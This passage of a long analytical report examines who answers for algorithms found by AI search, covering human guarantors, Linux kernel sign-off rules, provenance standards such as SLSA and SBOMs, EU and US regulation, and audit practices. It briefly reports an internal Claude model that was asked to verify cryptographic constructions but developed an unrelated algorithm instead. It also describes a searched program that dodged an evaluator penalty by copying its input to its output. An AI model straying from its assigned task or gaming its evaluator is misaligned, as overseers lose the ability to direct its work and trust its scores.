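The extra effort is harder to require. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel had in mind someone close enough to the research to check other people's parts of it. A vice-president who signs a hundred releases a year has the authority of a guarantor but probably doesn't know enough about each release to check it. The engineer who ran the search may know enough but lack the authority.

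### Two mathematicians who signed for a machine's algorithm

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives faster algorithms for two famous problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. APSP asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take time proportional to *n*² for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP, where *n* is the size of the input, and for decades nobody found substantially faster ones. Computer scientists came to assume that none existed, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. The new algorithms lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

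Anthropic's AI model Claude found the underlying algorithm. An employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it instead developed the algorithm in a session with no human input. Anthropic then shared the result with the two researchers under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. All of this appears in the paper under the heading "Acknowledgments and Methodology".

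No person devised the algorithm's logic, but two people have put their names to it and state that they "take full responsibility for this paper". Neither Claude nor the Anthropic employee is an author. The algorithm raises the same question of accountability as a discovered algorithm, although it falls outside the definition used here because no evaluator selected it by score. It is also too slow in practice to deploy.

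Alman and Vassilevska Williams were justified in saying so because they had worked on the result after receiving it. The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but computes only the entries needed, skipping intermediate steps that serve only the others. They traced it to methods published in 1981 and 1982, explained why so many steps can be skipped, and replaced one part of the argument with known results. They added a version that answers queries one at a time, and left out more complicated variants with slightly better exponents to keep the paper easy to follow. They had tried similar ideas without success, so few people were better placed to see how the machine's approach differed from theirs.

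After the paper was complete, Anthropic used another internal model to check its main results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The list of verified results does not include the query version or the algorithms for real numbers, so for those parts readers rely on the authors and on whoever checks their work.

Others were soon able to work with the algorithm too. On 14 October, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to explore possible simplifications, and ChatGPT and Codex to refine the text and check calculations. They too disclosed this and took responsibility for the manuscript.

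Both pairs qualify as authors under ICMJE's standard because they analysed and interpreted the result, wrote the text, approved it and agreed to answer for it. The standard does not require the central idea to be theirs. This precedent is useful for a company but hard to follow, because two leading specialists worked to understand a single algorithm. A company that releases discovered code every month would have to settle for less scrutiny of each algorithm.

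### A proof that its guarantors could not explain

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

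Alpöge signed the announcement alone and was open about how the work was divided, though the account is his own. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the search to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

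Other people acted as guarantors. The next day, volunteers from the two communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in the library.
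- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code was exactly the library's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The volunteers ran the proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. The mathematicians Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published their own checks, which they ran with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude's help matters little, because separately written checkers produced the verdicts and anyone can repeat the checks.

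These guarantors had neither contributed to the proof nor read it. They divided the job so that people judged whether the statement was the right one and programs checked whether the code proved it. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel expected guarantors to be contributors, but here independence made the guarantee stronger. Alpöge had not written the statement either, so he could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. A company could do the same by having someone outside the search team write the final tests.

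Nobody could yet explain the proof in full. Rubinstein's human-readable guide, a working draft written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright, and took some of its inputs from the Lean code. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one does not. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) also tells students that understanding is the goal, but welcomes the proof and expects mathematicians to work out how to understand it together.

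De Toffoli and Duede have a point about what mathematics is for, but their objection does not weaken the certificate, which concerns only whether the hypothesis is true. A missing explanation is more serious for a discovered algorithm, because an evaluator tests only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas the Riemann proof covers every case the hypothesis mentions. Engineers need some understanding of a program to judge how it will behave in other cases.

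### Why inventors are the wrong people to ask

Patent law also requires a named person when a machine has done much of the work, but the purpose is to assign credit. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. November 2025 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment. When one person uses AI to make an invention, the office asks whether that person conceived it, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. This guidance replaced a 2024 version that used the test for joint inventors to judge a person's contribution alongside the AI's.

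It is doubtful that anyone conceived Google's scheduling rule in this sense. The engineers wanted to strand fewer resources, but courts have held that a general goal or research plan is not enough for conception. The formula was in the database before anyone had thought of it. An engineer might reply that inventors in unpredictable fields sometimes complete an idea only when they see an experiment work, and that reading and understanding the formula was the equivalent moment. The guidance does not clearly settle this point.

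A discovered algorithm might therefore have a guarantor but no inventor, so looking for the person who had the idea is the wrong way to find the person who should answer for its use. Even when there is an inventor, that person need not be the guarantor, because inventors do not promise that their inventions work safely and have no duty to explain a failure or withdraw a product. If an engineer invented a charging rule and then left the company, the patent would still name that engineer long after somebody else had taken control of the code.

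### The human sign-off in Linux

In some software projects, contributors also sign their work. Thousands of people contribute to the kernel, the central part of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Since 2004, each proposed change to the kernel has carried a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. Maintainers who pass the change on add their own lines, so a finished change shows who handled it and in what order.

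By adding a Signed-off-by line, contributors agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the change under the project's licence. The line was not originally meant to certify that the code works, so someone can honestly sign a change that crashes computers.

The kernel's rule on AI requires more. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the developer Sasha Levin sought an agreed policy at a 2025 maintainers' meeting. The maintainers insisted on human accountability and the disclosure of tools, and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to document this but did not commit to enforcing it. The resulting guide, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off line. The human who submits the change must review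 all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

The maintainers have kept this rule while changing their minds about disclosure. In the Linux 7.0 kernel documentation, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Another proposal that month would have removed the requirement. By September the documentation used the shorter line. The guide's 5 November version has no section on attribution, though it still refers to separate guidance on generated content.

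Brauner's argument is sound for a maintainer deciding whether to accept a change, who has to read the code whichever model wrote it. It is less convincing for an investigator, because if one version of a model tended to write counters that overflow, the company would want to find everything else that version had written. ICMJE still asks for the name of the tool. An adopter can satisfy both concerns by recording the model's version in its own search log, where it doesn't serve as advertising.

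Kernel developers also use a "Reviewed-by" line, which is closer to what a guarantor of discovered code could say. Reviewers who add it state that they have examined the change, reported their concerns and believe it is sound and free of known problems. They explicitly do not guarantee that it will work in every situation, so the promise is limited enough for a person to keep.

### What a guarantor could truthfully certify

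The guarantor of a discovered algorithm cannot give a designer's reasons for its details or promise that it has no hidden faults. But the guarantor can know what the search was for, how the company tested the winner, where the tests stopped, and who can switch the code off. For the home battery, a truthful statement might read:

> The search minimized charging time at 20 °C within the safe current. We tested the rule it found in 240 simulated charges between 5 °C and 40 °C, and on ten real batteries at 20 °C. We have not tested it below 5 °C, where every battery must return to the old rule. I can order all batteries back to the old rule within 24 hours.

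The company in the example never wrote such a statement. If an engineer had been required to enter the lowest temperature tested, someone would probably have asked what happens in winter. Much of the statement's value comes before release, because having to write down what was tested can reveal an omission that nobody had noticed.

Goals can change during a search, as they did for the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, so the guarantor has to identify which version of the evaluator was used to choose the winning algorithm. The guarantor should also state whether the search had access to the test cases and how many times the team used the held-out test, since repeated use weakens it.

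Known limits are the hardest part, because nobody can list every condition that the tests left out. The company that forgot about freezing temperatures would also have forgotten to list them as untested. It is safer to state the range that the tests covered and treat everything outside it as unknown, including conditions the writer never considered. If the company later decides to sell batteries in Norway, whoever approves the expansion can compare the Norwegian climate with the 5 °C limit.

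The guarantor must actually be able to withdraw the code. For a discovered circuit, the guarantor would have to certify that withdrawal is impossible once the chips are installed, and the company should then demand much more testing before manufacture. A guarantor who changes jobs can also lose the authority to withdraw the code. A battery may last ten years, so the role needs a named successor who has read the statement and agreed to take over. ICMJE similarly expects one author to remain available after publication to answer criticism of the work.

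The person who signs for the code should work for the adopter, because the adopter chose the goal and the tests, and it controls the release. Google could name its own guarantor to certify that the search software returns the candidate it is described as returning, but that guarantor would not know the conditions in which the adopter uses the code, such as garages in winter.

### When the signature only absorbs blame

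Making one person sign may simply give the company someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators' mistakes. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel had gone out, which suggested that the valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

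An engineer who signs for several hundred lines of discovered code could be in a similar position. The score is like the light because it looks like information about the program's safety but may show only that the program satisfied the evaluator. The employer would normally pay any compensation, but the engineer could still lose their job and reputation.

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on how much a reviewer can learn by reading the code. Experiments on this from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results, and none tested discovered algorithms.

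Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), asked 29 experts to review programs containing planted faults. Experts who started from a review written by a language model tended to concentrate on the places it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than experts working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A guarantor who starts from an AI-written summary of the winning program may therefore miss problems that the summary omits. The experts were reviewing ordinary programs and knew what the code was meant to do. Discovered code is probably harder to review, because it has no designer whose intentions the reviewer can check each line against.

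Reviewers notice problems that automated tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 changes written by AI. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers were not very consistent, however. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and METR's estimate allows for this. A signature from such a reviewer adds information to a test score, but another reviewer might well have decided differently.

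People can also run an AI tool and learn little about what it produced. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic gave 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, a task using an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill a guarantor needs most after an accident. The study is small, and the gap may be narrower for a battery engineer who already knows the subject well. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that whoever ran the search understands the result.

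Developers who later work on the code may fare better. *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Markus Borg and colleagues, reports an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI. Those who inherited the AI-assisted code took about as long and produced work of about the same quality as the rest. AI assistance alone does not make code unmanageable, though in this experiment a person had decided what each feature should do.

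These results make it hard to believe anyone who promises to have "fully understood" a long, machine-discovered program, and a company that demands such a promise is making the signer a crumple zone that absorbs the blame. The results cast less doubt on the narrower statement about the battery. An engineer can establish which temperatures the company tested without understanding every line of the charging rule, and can fairly be blamed for stating them wrongly. The guarantor can certify more when the code is short enough to explain, as Google's scheduling rule is.

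Elish's objection is also about power, which a better-worded statement cannot fix. A kernel maintainer can reject a change without losing anything, but an engineer whose manager has already announced a charging time of 48 minutes may be free to refuse only in theory. Suppose this engineer asks for the €5,000 cold-chamber test and the manager turns it down to meet the launch date. The engineer can still truthfully record that nobody tested the rule in the cold, but the manager decided to release it anyway, so the manager's name should be on the statement.

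## Provenance requirements for software

A signed statement about a charging rule is useful only if people can tell which code it describes. If the battery company changes the rule after an engineer signs for it, or ships a different version by mistake, the engineer has vouched for a program that no battery is running. Software companies deal with this by keeping provenance records, which trace a finished program back to the files and steps that produced it.

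Many of these provenance records are a response to attacks. Intruders at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, took over the system that built the company's product from source code and added malicious code during each build. Reviewing the source code the company's programmers wrote would not have revealed it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for preventing such tampering, cites SolarWinds as an example.

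Provenance tools are good at showing that nobody altered the code between the programmer and the customer. They show much less about what happened before the code reached the programmer's files, including the search that produced a discovered algorithm.

### One charging rule, from repository to battery

Suppose an engineer at the battery company copies rule B from the search results into the file that controls charging, and submits the change to the company's repository, which stores every version of the code. A colleague approves the change, and the repository saves the new version under a digest, a short string computed from the contents of the files. Changing a single character would produce a different digest, so the digest identifies exactly one version. The repository's history also shows who handled the change, as the sign-off lines in the Linux kernel do.

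A build server then fetches that version, compiles it into firmware (the program that runs inside the battery) and issues an in-toto attestation, a signed claim about one step in making a piece of software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* divides the claim into a subject, which is the file in question, identified by its digest; a predicate type, which says what kind of claim it is; and the predicate, which holds the details. In plain English, this one would read:

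> The company's build server produced the firmware file with digest 9f4c… on 3 March from repository version 7a1e…

The signature shows that whoever holds the build server's key made the claim and that nobody has altered it since.

The company also prepares a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of components. For the battery, it would list the operating system, the wireless library and the encryption library, with their suppliers and versions. If somebody finds a flaw in the wireless library, the company can search its inventories for every product that uses that library. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued with partners in July. It raises the minimum number of data fields from 7 to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing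 components*. The additions include component hashes (digests) and a record of how the company generated the inventory. Rule B would probably not have its own entry, because it is a few lines inside the company's firmware, which the inventory lists as a single component.

After the fire, an investigator could read the firmware from another battery of the same model, compute its digest, find the matching attestation and learn within minutes who submitted and approved rule B. But the records go back only to the repository, where rule B replaces the old rule in a single step. The history lists a "parent" of the new version, but this is the previous version of the company's files, not the program from which rule B descended in the search. None of the records include the other candidates, the evaluator or the list of test temperatures.

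### What SLSA's levels prove

SLSA grades software on two scales, one for the build and one for the source code. The table applies the levels in SLSA's *Build* and *Source* to the charging rule.

| Level | Main requirement | What it shows about rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of the build | Which version of the code the company says it used |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Nobody changed the firmware after the build |
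| Build 3 | Strong protection of the build platform | Even an insider would have struggled to change the firmware during the build |
| Source 1 | Version control | The exact text of the rule |
| Source 2 | A continuous, tamper-resistant history | When the rule entered the code and who submitted it |
| Source 3 | The repository enforces the company's own controls | Which required checks took place |
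| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to each change | No one person could have added the rule alone |

SLSA requires a trusted person to be human, so a language model cannot be one of the two reviewers at Source level 4. It makes an exception for "trusted robots", such as Dependabot, a tool that automatically updates outdated components. A company's search could use the same exception to add winning programs to the code without review, but it seems to qualify only if changes to its evaluator also need a second person's approval. This is because SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation whose codebase no one can influence unilaterally, and an engineer who can edit the evaluator alone can steer what the search produces. Requiring this approval would be sensible for any adopter, because a reviewer who looks only at the winning code may never see that a test is missing.

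The battery company could ship rule B at the highest level on both scales. Every statement in its records would be true, but the battery would still charge at full current in a freezing garage.

### Treating the search as an earlier build

*Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022) described part of this gap three years before Google announced AlphaEvolve. It noted that existing formats recorded nothing about how the resulting software behaves, and proposed a format for signed claims about a program's properties, with supporting evidence. A claim can also state the conditions under which it holds. The battery company could sign a claim that the rule keeps the current within the safe limit between 5 °C and 40 °C, and tie that claim to the digest of the code.

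The search fits well into SLSA's format for build records. Like a build, a search turns inputs into an output, though its output is source code. When a customer's computer prepares the configuration for a build, SLSA already lets the company treat that preparation as a separate build with its own attestation. An adopter could similarly sign a record of the search whose subject is the file containing rule B. The seed program, the problem statement and the version of the evaluator would go under "external parameters", the field for inputs that the user controls, and the test cases would go under "resolved dependencies".

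The search log could go under "byproducts", which holds material that may help in debugging or after an incident. SLSA recommends keeping only intermediate files that are likely to be useful and hard to reproduce, which excludes most build files because anyone can rebuild them. A search log qualifies because Pelleriti and colleagues found that repeating a prompt almost never produced the same program again.

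This record would be harder to trust than an ordinary build record. SLSA's higher build levels rely on a platform that the person requesting the build cannot interfere with. In an AlphaEvolve search on Google Cloud, no single platform runs the whole process. Google could sign a claim that its models generated the candidate, but the score comes from the adopter's machine, where an engineer could change it before signing. A claim about the score would therefore be about as reliable as a record at Build level 1, which SLSA describes as "trivial to bypass or forge". An outsider could still check the score in minutes by rerunning the evaluator on rule B, without repeating the search, but only if the company has kept the evaluator and its test cases.

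Adopters would also have to agree on a format. If every company invents its own names for the evaluator and the score, a customer's software cannot check them automatically and, under SLSA's rules, should normally ignore fields it doesn't recognise. The in-toto project accepts proposals for new predicate types, but there seems to be no agreed type for a search.

A company can make the record compulsory internally. At Source level 3, the repository can enforce the company's own controls and publish the result under a label beginning "ORG_SOURCE_". The battery company could define a label for discovered code that has a held-out test, and have the repository refuse any discovered code without such a test. The company would decide what the label means, so a customer would need to read the definition before relying on the label.

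### Formats for AI models and AI-written code

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for SBOMs, both have sections for describing AI models that are part of a product or system. The battery contains no model, only a rule that a model helped to write.

The difference matters when a company tries to fill in the fields. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is a free-text field where developers explain how they trained a model, including the metrics they used to judge it. A description of a search would look much the same, with the evaluator in place of the metrics. But to use the field, the company would have to list its charging rule as an AI model, which could mislead customers and regulators about what is inside the battery.

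The general-purpose parts of both formats are more suitable. SPDX describes software as a network of items joined by labelled relationships, including "ancestor of" and "has test case", which could connect rule B to its seed program and its tests. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a trial version of the next release has 76 relationship types, up from 59.

Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). CycloneDX lets each component carry a pedigree. Companies normally use the pedigree to show that they have modified a copy of somebody else's library, but it could also hold the chain of parent programs. Another section, called "formulation" (CycloneDX, *Releases*), describes the workflow that produced a component. Version 1.7 also added "citations", which identify who supplied each piece of information.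 Citations would be useful for a search, because Google can vouch for the models and the adopter for the tests.

Several proposals from 2026 deal specifically with AI-written code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft from the maker of a popular AI programming tool, records which lines a model wrote, which model wrote them and where to find the conversation that produced them. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from development teams and rated the draft "Assess", the consultancy's label for technology worth exploring.

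For rule B, Agent Trace would identify the Google model that wrote each line. The link to the conversation would help less, because it would lead to one prompt out of thousands and would not explain why this program won. The draft has no fields for an evaluator, a score or a lineage, though companies can add any data in a "metadata" field. Cursor excludes judging code quality from the draft's goals.

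Other proposals record more of the process. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose an internet standard for replaying an AI agent's whole session, including its messages, reasoning and tool use. This record could include a score if the agent ran the evaluator as a tool. The draft *Predicate Specification* (2026) defines an in-toto claim that covers the model, the instructions it received and whether a person approved the result. In July, TODO Group (2026) described a demonstration that combines in-toto and SLSA with a required number of human approvals, and keeps the resulting claims attached to the code when the code moves to another repository.

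These proposals mostly assume that the instructions given to an AI agent explain the code it writes. When an algorithm is found by automated search, most of what the company asked for is in the evaluator that scores the candidates, so a record of the prompts alone would omit it.

Existing formats could hold most of the important facts about a search, but each has a drawback.

| Fact about the search | Closest existing field | Drawback |
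|---|---|---|
| Version of the evaluator | External parameters in a SLSA build record | No agreed name for it |
| Result of the held-out test | Test-result claim in in-toto | Doesn't reveal which tests are missing |
| Conditions in which the rule is safe | Conditions of a SCAI claim | The company chooses which claims to make |
| Lineage | Pedigree in CycloneDX | Designed for modified copies of libraries |
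| Language model | Model identifier in Agent Trace | Still a draft |

For the battery, the test-result claim has the most serious drawback. In in-toto, this claim has fields for the overall result, the configuration and the names of the tests that passed, produced warnings or failed. The claim for rule B would show a pass and a list of successful tests. Readers would notice that none of the tests took place below freezing only if they thought of cold weather themselves.

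### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It covers a home battery that receives updates, but not Google's scheduling rule or FM Logistic's routing rule, which the companies use internally and don't sell. The Act therefore excludes most of the discovered algorithms that companies have described publicly.

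The first major duty took effect on 11 September 2026. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that manufacturers must report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. The duty also applies to open-source software stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent they are involved in developing the product. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market.

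The fire would probably not trigger this duty, because no attacker was involved and the battery's security did not fail. The duty would apply if the search had deleted a check on incoming commands and criminals had used the gap to overcharge batteries remotely. The company would then have to describe the vulnerability and its remedy, but not explain that a search had removed the check. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the main notification and must give the likely root cause, which a company without a search log might have trouble identifying.

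Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to prepare technical documentation that includes a cybersecurity risk assessment, information on the product's design and development, and reports of the tests that show it meets the Act's security requirements. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years or for as long as they support the product, whichever is longer. They must also draw up a machine-readable SBOM listing at least the product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly. They don't have to publish the SBOM, but the authorities can ask for it.

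None of these provisions mentions a search. The closest is the duty to document design and development. If a company wrote only that a search had produced the code, a regulator could reasonably find the documentation inadequate. But the documentation has to show that the product is secure against attack, so the company could comply in full without recording the temperatures at which it tested the charging rule.

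### American federal policy

The United States came closest to a general provenance requirement through its purchasing rules. A 2022 Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-22-18, required federal agencies to collect a form in which software suppliers attested to secure development practices. Suppliers attested, among other things, that they maintained provenance for their own code and for third-party components as far as feasible. The chief executive or an employee authorized to bind the company had to sign the form.

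The Trump administration dismantled this system in two steps. It first withdrew a directive to write the form into federal procurement regulations (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Then, in January 2026, budget director Vought rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), describing the old requirements as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

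Agencies may still use the form and may write contracts that entitle them to an SBOM on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier materials as discretionary resources. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and adopt assurance policies that match their risks. An inventory would show that an agency owns the battery, but not how the company developed the charging rule.

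The change matters less for discovered algorithms than for software security in general. The battery company could have signed the old form honestly if it had recorded who added rule B to the repository and which libraries the firmware used. The new policy also lets agencies ask for more. An agency that buys batteries for a research station in Alaska could require the supplier to disclose the lowest temperature it tested, but each agency has to think of such questions itself. Under Vought's memorandum, the head of each agency is responsible for judging the security risks of what the agency buys.

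### Whether origin matters if it does not show safety

One objection to all these records is that they show where code came from without making it safer, and the people who promote them largely agree. SLSA lists code quality among the things it doesn't cover, and according to the slides for OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, it doesn't by itself fix flaws in a program's logic. Rule B has this kind of flaw. The records may do some harm if a customer sees a high SLSA level and assumes that somebody has checked how the charging rule works in winter.

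After an accident, the company has to find the other dangerous batteries. Suppose it has sold 40,000, of which 9,000 run firmware containing rule B. If it has recorded the digest of the firmware in each battery, it can send the old rule to those 9,000 the same evening. Otherwise it must restrict all 40,000 or guess which ones are affected. The records also let an investigator find the person who approved the rule and ask what they had checked. OWASP lists incident triage and audits among the tasks that provenance helps with.

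This is a good reason to keep provenance records, but it also shows why the existing ones are insufficient for discovered algorithms. Suppose the company used the same evaluator to find charging rules for an electric scooter and a cordless drill, and nobody tested those rules below freezing either. The code differs between the products, so the digests don't match and the SBOMs share no suspicious component. Searching for everything the same language model wrote would turn up a lot of harmless code, and would miss the drill if its charging rules were found using a newer model.

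Faults in ordinary software often spread when companies reuse a component, and an SBOM is designed to trace them. Faults in discovered algorithms can also spread through a shared evaluator, even between products that share no code. If the company had recorded the evaluator's digest with each winning program, it could have found all three products with one query. It would also have needed to keep the evaluator itself, because a digest can verify a file but cannot be used to recreate a deleted one.

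## How auditors examine code without a designer

Provenance records can identify the charging rule in a battery and the person who approved it, but an audit is still needed to judge whether the rule is fit for use. An audit needs a criterion that states what must be true of the code, evidence about whether the code meets it, an examiner who is independent of the people who want the code released, and a consequence if the code fails, such as a delayed launch.

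The battery company's search produced plenty of evidence but nothing else on that list. An auditor who reran the evaluator on rule B would get the same score and learn only that the company had reported it honestly. The criterion has to come from outside the search. For the battery, it might be that the current never exceeds the safe limit at any temperature a garage can reach.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, describes the examiner's work as "effective challenge". Examiners need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An engineer who notices that a cold test is missing but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

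None of this requires a designer, but many audit procedures include a step where the auditor asks why the code is the way it is and expects somebody to know. The table lists the main steps in three established practices.

| Practice | Step | Can a discovered algorithm pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | State what the software must do | Yes |
| Aircraft software | Write requirements detailed enough to code from | Only if engineers write them after the code |
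| Aircraft software | Trace every piece of code to a requirement | Yes, if the code is short enough to explain |
| Aircraft software | Test against the requirements | Yes |
| Bank models | Assess the idea behind the model | Only with substitutes, such as comparison with other models |
| Bank models | Compare its estimates with real outcomes | Yes |
| Automated trading | Show that it does not behave in unintended ways | Only if the firm has written down what it intends |
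| Automated trading | Record who made each change | Yes, but the name means less |
| Automated trading | Have a named person authorise the release | Yes |
| Automated trading | Be able to stop it at once | Yes |

### Tracing aircraft code to requirements

DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual way to satisfy US and European regulators that aircraft software is safe. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. If an aircraft maker wanted to install a battery whose charging rule came from a search, the rule would probably have to meet level A, which has 71 objectives, because a battery fire in flight can destroy the aircraft.

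Engineers normally start with the aircraft's needs and write high-level requirements, such as a maximum current at each temperature. They then expand these into low-level requirements, which tell a programmer everything needed to write the code. Reviewers check that every requirement leads to some code and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

A search goes straight from the high-level goal to the code, without producing low-level requirements. The aircraft maker could read the winning rule and write those requirements afterwards, and DO-178C allows such reverse engineering when older software lacks documents. But a requirement copied from the code repeats any mistake in the code. If the rule multiplies the current by 0.83, the requirement will also specify 0.83, and the code will pass a test against it whether or not 0.83 is safe.

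DO-178C requires developers to justify each detail that no higher requirement explains and to pass the detail to safety engineers, who ask whether it could create a hazard. "This value scored best" is a weak justification, though engineers who tune a number by experiment often have no better one. The safety engineers can check for hazards without knowing why the search chose the value, because they only need to know what it does.

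Tracing can also catch problems that don't show up in a score. In the noise-filter experiment by Ai and colleagues, one program avoided a penalty by copying the last value of its input to its output. No requirement would have called for the line of code that did this, so a reviewer would have had to explain or remove it. Tracing from requirements to code would reveal that a search had deleted a cold-weather check, because the requirement for the check would no longer lead to any code. This would work only if someone had written that requirement.

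A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that produce or check aircraft software. A company has to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable, only if the tool replaces some of the work that DO-178C requires. If the aircraft maker wanted to install level A code from a search without verifying it, the search software would have to meet the strictest of five levels, which is about as demanding as the standard for the flight software. A language model could not realistically pass, because nobody can trace its billions of internal numbers to requirements. If the maker verifies the code in full, the search needs no qualification, so aviation already has a workable way to accept code from an untrusted source.

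The evaluator is easier to qualify than the search. If the aircraft maker wants to count the evaluator's runs as official tests, it has to show that the evaluator detects the errors it is meant to detect. This is a routine demand for an ordinary program, and the evaluator usually falls under the least strict qualification level. The tests also have to come from the requirements, so 60 cases chosen to make the search run quickly would not be enough.

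### Validating a bank's model

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued SR 11-7, guidance that asked American banks to have their models validated by people who had not developed them and had no stake in the result. Banks followed it until April 2026, when three agencies replaced it with the guidance that describes effective challenge. The new guidance is weaker and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

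Validators assess whether a model is conceptually sound, compare its estimates with real outcomes, and monitor it in use. Suppose a bank uses an automated search to find a formula that estimates how much it will lose on each loan. Comparing the estimates with outcomes is straightforward because the bank can run the formula on loans from years not used in the search. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess because a validator would normally ask why the developer chose these variables and combined them in this way, but no developer made those choices.

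In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve accepts that examining a model's theory may suit some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. A validator could vary one input at a time to see whether the estimated loss moves in a sensible direction, and compare the formula with the one the bank already uses.

Some searches now record something like a reason for the code they produce. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to existing search systems that has the language model diagnose the parent program's weaknesses and state a strategy before it writes any code. The system stores the strategy with the candidate. The addition improved results by an average of 20.6% on four computer-systems tasks, so an adopter might want it for performance alone. A validator can use the stated strategy as a hypothesis about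 how the program works, but like the comments that language models leave in code, it is poor evidence that the program works that way. The system also skips the strategy step about a fifth of the time to keep the search varied.

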